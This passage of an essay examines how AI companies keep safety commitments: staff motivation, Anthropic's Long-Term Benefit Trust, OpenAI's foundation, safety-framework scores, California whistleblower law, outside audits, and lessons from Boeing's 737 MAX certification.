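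The best available estimate of the number of safety staff is very rough. In March, Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone in the industry focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner holds perhaps 300 to 400 people. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up less than 8% of its staff in September.

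Any such count depends on what qualifies as safety work. A narrow definition covers research on alignment and tests for dangerous abilities, while a broader one also includes the people who protect models from theft or stop customers from misusing them. The number can also change quickly, because a company can move people into safety work and back out just as fast. The 100 or more model builders whom Anthropic began moving to alignment, security and related work in November would be a large addition to a group small enough to fit on one plane.

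Job titles are a poor guide to motives. Some people in safety teams enjoy the technical puzzles and would be equally happy making models faster, while some engineers who do that work joined because they feared what a careless company would do. Resignation letters and petitions show what some employees think, but the people who write and sign them aren't a random sample. No AI company is known to have published a survey of why its recruits joined, or of how the answers have changed over time.

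Such a survey would be most useful if it separated staff by the year they joined. It would then show whether approval of the company's direction had risen because leaders persuaded people who joined before a disputed change, or only because the company replaced its critics with recruits who approved from the start. A company could also ask recruits which offers they had turned down and how much those jobs paid, because such answers would be harder to fake than enthusiasm.

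### Hiring for skill instead

Perhaps the motives of safety staff don't matter much. Hospitals don't ask whether a pathologist is passionate about defeating cancer, and patients mostly care whether the diagnosis is right. A specialist who finds flaws in AI models for a living has a reputation to protect and may want to work elsewhere. Companies that hire for skill can also choose from many more people, including some who don't share the outlook common among safety-minded recruits.

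Skill can outweigh enthusiasm. Suppose a tester's chance of finding a flaw is skill multiplied by effort, each on a scale from 0 to 1. An expert with no strong feelings about AI has a skill of 0.8 and an effort of 0.7, so finds the flaw 56% of the time. A less skilled tester who believes in the mission has a skill of 0.6 and an effort of 0.9, so finds it 54% of the time. A company could probably raise the expert's effort further with good management.

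The Zambian experiment gives this argument some support. Being among the three most skilled applicants for a post raised a person's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, compared with three to seven points for being among the three most prosocial. The recruits panels chose from the more skilled pool did much better work, but they were about as prosocial as the other recruits. The experiment therefore shows the value of adding skill to motivation rather than replacing motivation with skill. In Uganda, where the leaflets changed recruits' motivation but not their education, the more prosocial women did better work.

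The comparison between the expert and the believer also assumes that the employer wants the flaw found. If leaders lose interest and the expert's effort falls to 0.4, the expert finds the flaw only 32% of the time. The believer's effort might also fall, for the reasons given earlier, but the believer has a reason of their own to keep looking. Motivation also matters after a test. An expert hired for skill can write as good a report as anyone, but if leaders ignore it, sending it again more forcefully may not help the expert's career.

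The Zambian experiment did not test whether skill is enough after a mission shift, because the health ministry wanted its workers to visit households throughout. Testing this would require following specialists whose employer had stopped caring about the results.

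## Safeguards that do not depend on staff motivation

A company can put some of its checks in its ownership, in the law or with outsiders, so that they are hard to weaken when staff and priorities change. This limits what its leaders can do later, but they may have a selfish reason to want that limit.

### Why a promise about the mission has to bind

Besley and Ghatak's compromise mission, halfway between the employer's ideal and the worker's, gets more effort from the worker. But once the worker has made that effort, the employer would prefer to switch to its own ideal. The table uses the same numbers as the earlier compromise example.

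| What happens to the mission | Worker's effort | Employer's payoff | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer insists on its own ideal from the start | 0.36 | 0.130 | 0.065 |
| Employer agrees to the midpoint and keeps to it | 0.405 | 0.164 | 0.082 |
| Employer promises the midpoint, then switches after the work is done | 0.405 | 0.182 | 0.027 |

If the employer breaks the promise, it gains 0.018 and the worker loses two thirds of the expected payoff. A worker who foresees this won't believe the promise, so the employer gets 0.130, as in the first row. An employer that can make a binding promise gets 0.164, which is 0.034 more.

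Concern for its reputation can help hold an employer to its promise. If nobody believes the employer again after it breaks the promise once, it gains 0.018 now and loses 0.034 in every later round. The employer does better by keeping the promise as long as the chance of each further round is more than about one in three. A company has less reason to care what its researchers will believe next year if it expects AI to replace them soon.

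Besley and Ghatak note that nonprofit status would add nothing if a contract could specify the mission. But "safe AI" is too vague for a court to enforce, so organisations look for substitutes for a contract. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer explained in 2001 how nonprofit status can serve as one. The head of a nonprofit can't take its profits as cash, only as perks such as a nicer office, which are worth less.

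Nonprofit status reduces a leader's temptation to cut safety work, but a large enough saving can still outweigh the leader's reluctance. Suppose a cut would save $10 million, and the leader would feel as bad about it as about losing $6 million. An owner who can keep the $10 million makes the cut. The head of a nonprofit, who gets only perks worth $4 million, doesn't. If the saving were $20 million, the perks would be worth $8 million and the nonprofit would make the cut too.

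Besley and Ghatak also suggest appointing trustees to guard the mission, choosing a leader who believes in it, and promoting from within. The last two still depend on motivation, so trustees are the more relevant option here.

A device that stops leaders from dropping good promises will also stop them from dropping bad ones. Grimes, Williams and Zhao argue in *Anchors Aweigh* that an organisation that departs from its established image may look less authentic but more responsive to a changing world, and can end up better off. Anthropic defended its revised scaling policy in much the same way. There is therefore a case for making changes slow, visible and subject to someone else's consent, rather than impossible.

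### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Under the original design, the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It now elects four of seven (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). The founders elect the other three through a special share with 50.1% of the general vote. Trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms they can renew indefinitely, so a new owner couldn't simply appoint friendlier trustees.

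The trustees' power is indirect. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. A trustee who thought a model was dangerous couldn't block its release, but could help replace directors, and the new directors could overrule the chief executive. That might work against a gradual change of goals, but it would be too slow to stop a launch a week away.

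Vacancies also weaken the trust. In early October 2026, one of the four board seats it fills was empty, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board, but the vacancy left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie.

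It is hard to tell who could abolish or weaken the trust, because the agreement that governs it isn't public. Before the listing, loops found, nobody could convert the trust's special share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent, but the agreement presumably allowed some large majority of shareholders to dissolve the trust. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that it will run the company only once enough founders have left, the trust offers little protection against the founders changing their minds, but more against their successors.

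*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes a passage in which the trust's designers say that the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders have the right to enforce the trust's terms. The trust is supposed to balance the financial interests of those same parties.

Shareholders have a separate right under Delaware law to sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to weigh its public purpose. In a listed company, the plaintiffs together need to own only $2 million of shares, and many Anthropic employees have more than that. Such a suit would probably fail, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. The legal form mostly permits directors to act on the public purpose. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis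 gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer whatever they thought of him. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price, but nothing would have forced them to refuse.

There is no public record of the trust's directors overruling Anthropic's management. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

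### The OpenAI Foundation

In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, but pressure from staff and investors reversed the decision within days (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but that power was of little use once almost nobody would work for the leader the board preferred.

After OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. A safety committee can reverse decisions by OpenAI's executives. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained commitments from OpenAI before letting the restructuring proceed. One requires the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security.

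The officials who can enforce OpenAI's arrangement gain nothing from the company's profits, which gives it one advantage over Anthropic's. But they would first have to learn that something was wrong, and a state law office is poorly placed to judge whether a model's safety tests were good enough.

Glaeser and Shleifer's argument is only partly reassuring here. The Foundation's directors can't take its wealth for themselves, but nearly all of it is a stake in OpenAI. The more the company earns, the more the Foundation can give away, so even a director who cares only about good causes has a reason to want fast growth.

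It isn't clear whether the safety committee would overrule reluctant executives. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't settle this, because public accounts attribute the decision to internal tests and don't mention the committee overruling anyone.

### Published safety frameworks

A company's safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is easier to change than its ownership, because the company can rewrite it alone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, revised its framework between February and August 2025. xAI changed "would" to "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and it gave no clear justification. Anthropic, by contrast, explained its 2026 revision at length.

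Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and this combined best score was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who can challenge them, at 20% versus 75%. AI companies could adopt the risk committees and internal auditors that banks and airlines have had for decades.

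The scores for risk culture were mostly very low, with eight companies at 10% or less. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, partly for holding regular safety drills and interviewing engineers about early signs of danger. Anthropic scored 50%, largely for compulsory training in information security, which is weak evidence of how its staff treat a worrying test result.

Scores for speak-up culture, meaning how well a framework protects people who raise concerns, varied more. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90%. Anthropic had committed to anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but contained no commitment against retaliation. Most of the others scored 10% or less.

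These scores measure what companies have written down, so they can't show whether anyone has used a reporting channel or what happened to people who did. Anthropic's scores also appear to be based on the wording of its policy before the February 2026 revision.

California's SB 53 now gives the frameworks some legal force. It allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter, based on Mowshowitz's revenue figure of $16.8 billion. Fining companies for breaking their own promises also encourages them to promise less. The law limits this by listing topics that every framework must cover and by requiring companies to publish a justification for any important change, which xAI would have had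 to do.

### What whistleblower law protects

A company can't withdraw legal protections for whistleblowers the way it can withdraw its own reporting policy. But American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worries AI safety staff is legal.

In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended clear protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. The state's governor had requested the report, but it had no legal force. SB 53, signed that September and in force since 1 January 2026, created some of that protection. It bars employers from punishing covered staff for reporting a violation of the law, or for reporting that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if a single incident could kill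 or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and brief their directors every quarter.

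The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but an engineer who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did, might not. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to journalists or outside evaluators.

That second limit could matter in a case like Tomek Korbak's. He says OpenAI dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI disputes. METR isn't on the list of protected recipients, so even if a court accepted his account, he would probably have to rely on another law or on concerns he had also raised internally.

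SB 53 is also poorly suited to gradual changes in goals. Suppose a company cuts its testing time by a tenth every few months. No single cut poses a specific and substantial danger, so staff who notice the trend may have no protection until the company is close to a disaster. Courts do not seem to have ruled yet on how serious a danger must be for the protection to apply.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. Since Anthropic's listing, federal law has protected its staff if they report fraud against shareholders, as it does at other public companies. That would help someone who believed the company was misleading investors about its safety work, but not someone who only thought it was doing too little. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

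### Outside audits

An outside auditor doesn't risk losing a promotion by reporting a problem. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent evaluators are also far more numerous and varied in background than any company's staff could be, which should help catch problems that like-minded staff all miss. They add that companies have discouraged independent evaluation by threatening to ban researchers who expose flaws. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for legal protection for this work.

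Under company frameworks, auditors have limited scope and independence. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 90% for promising annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. They gave Anthropic 75% for a roughly annual review, but that review checks only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. None of the 12 companies promised not to interfere with what outside evaluators write, so all scored zero on that point.

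METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in tested outside scrutiny on a serious failure, but OpenAI had invited METR to investigate. A company can decline, narrow or end an audit like this, and its leaders have the most reason to do so when their goals have changed, because they then have the most to hide.

### Rules need people to use them

A reporting channel only helps if someone uses it. Suppose a given danger has an 80% chance of being reported at a company with committed staff and a 10% chance at one with indifferent staff. Leaders act on 20% of reports if the channel is weak and 80% if it is strong. Replacing the weak channel with the strong one raises the share of dangers that leaders act on from 16% to 64% at the first company, but only from 2% to 8% at the second.

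In this example, structure and motivation each make the other more valuable. A company that lets its motivated staff leave therefore loses most of the benefit of its whistleblower policy, even if the policy stays the same.

Audits partly substitute for motivated staff, and they help most where those staff have left. If an auditor catches 30% of dangers without any help from staff, the share of dangers dealt with rises by about 11 percentage points at the committed company with the strong channel, and by about 28 points at the indifferent company with the same channel. Audits can't fully replace motivated staff, because auditors work much better when somebody inside tells them where to look.

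### Boeing's procedures after 1997

Aviation has relied on formal safety procedures for much longer than AI has, and investigators have examined Boeing's procedures in detail. Boeing merged with a rival, McDonnell Douglas, in 1997. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and later became Boeing's chief executive, was unusually open about changing the company's priorities. He told the Chicago Tribune in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm".

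The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still had to certify every new airliner, and it still delegated much of the work to Boeing engineers who acted on its behalf. The FAA had once appointed these engineers and dealt with them directly, but under a system that Boeing adopted in 2009, the company selected them and they reported to its managers.

In 2011 Boeing launched the 737 MAX, under pressure from a more fuel-efficient Airbus aircraft. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing staff had worried in 2013 that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and one of the engineers acting for the FAA agreed. Crashes of the 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed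 346 people.

The committee also published the results of Boeing's 2016 survey of the engineers who acted for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. These engineers had the formal authority to withhold approval, but they depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in a similar position, but the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust are not.

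The merger was not solely to blame. The first crash came more than 20 years later, competition from Airbus would have put pressure on any management, and the government itself chose to delegate more. Whatever the cause, a legally required check stayed in place while the people operating it lost much of their independence.

Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA a say in choosing these engineers and by banning interference with their work. An expert panel created by the same law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them. The panel also found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture.

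A month before that report, a panel covering an unused door had blown off a 737 MAX in flight. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to allow a repair, then closed it without refitting the four bolts that held it in place. Boeing's rules required a written record whenever anyone opened such a panel, and the record would have triggered an inspection, but investigators found that nobody had made one.
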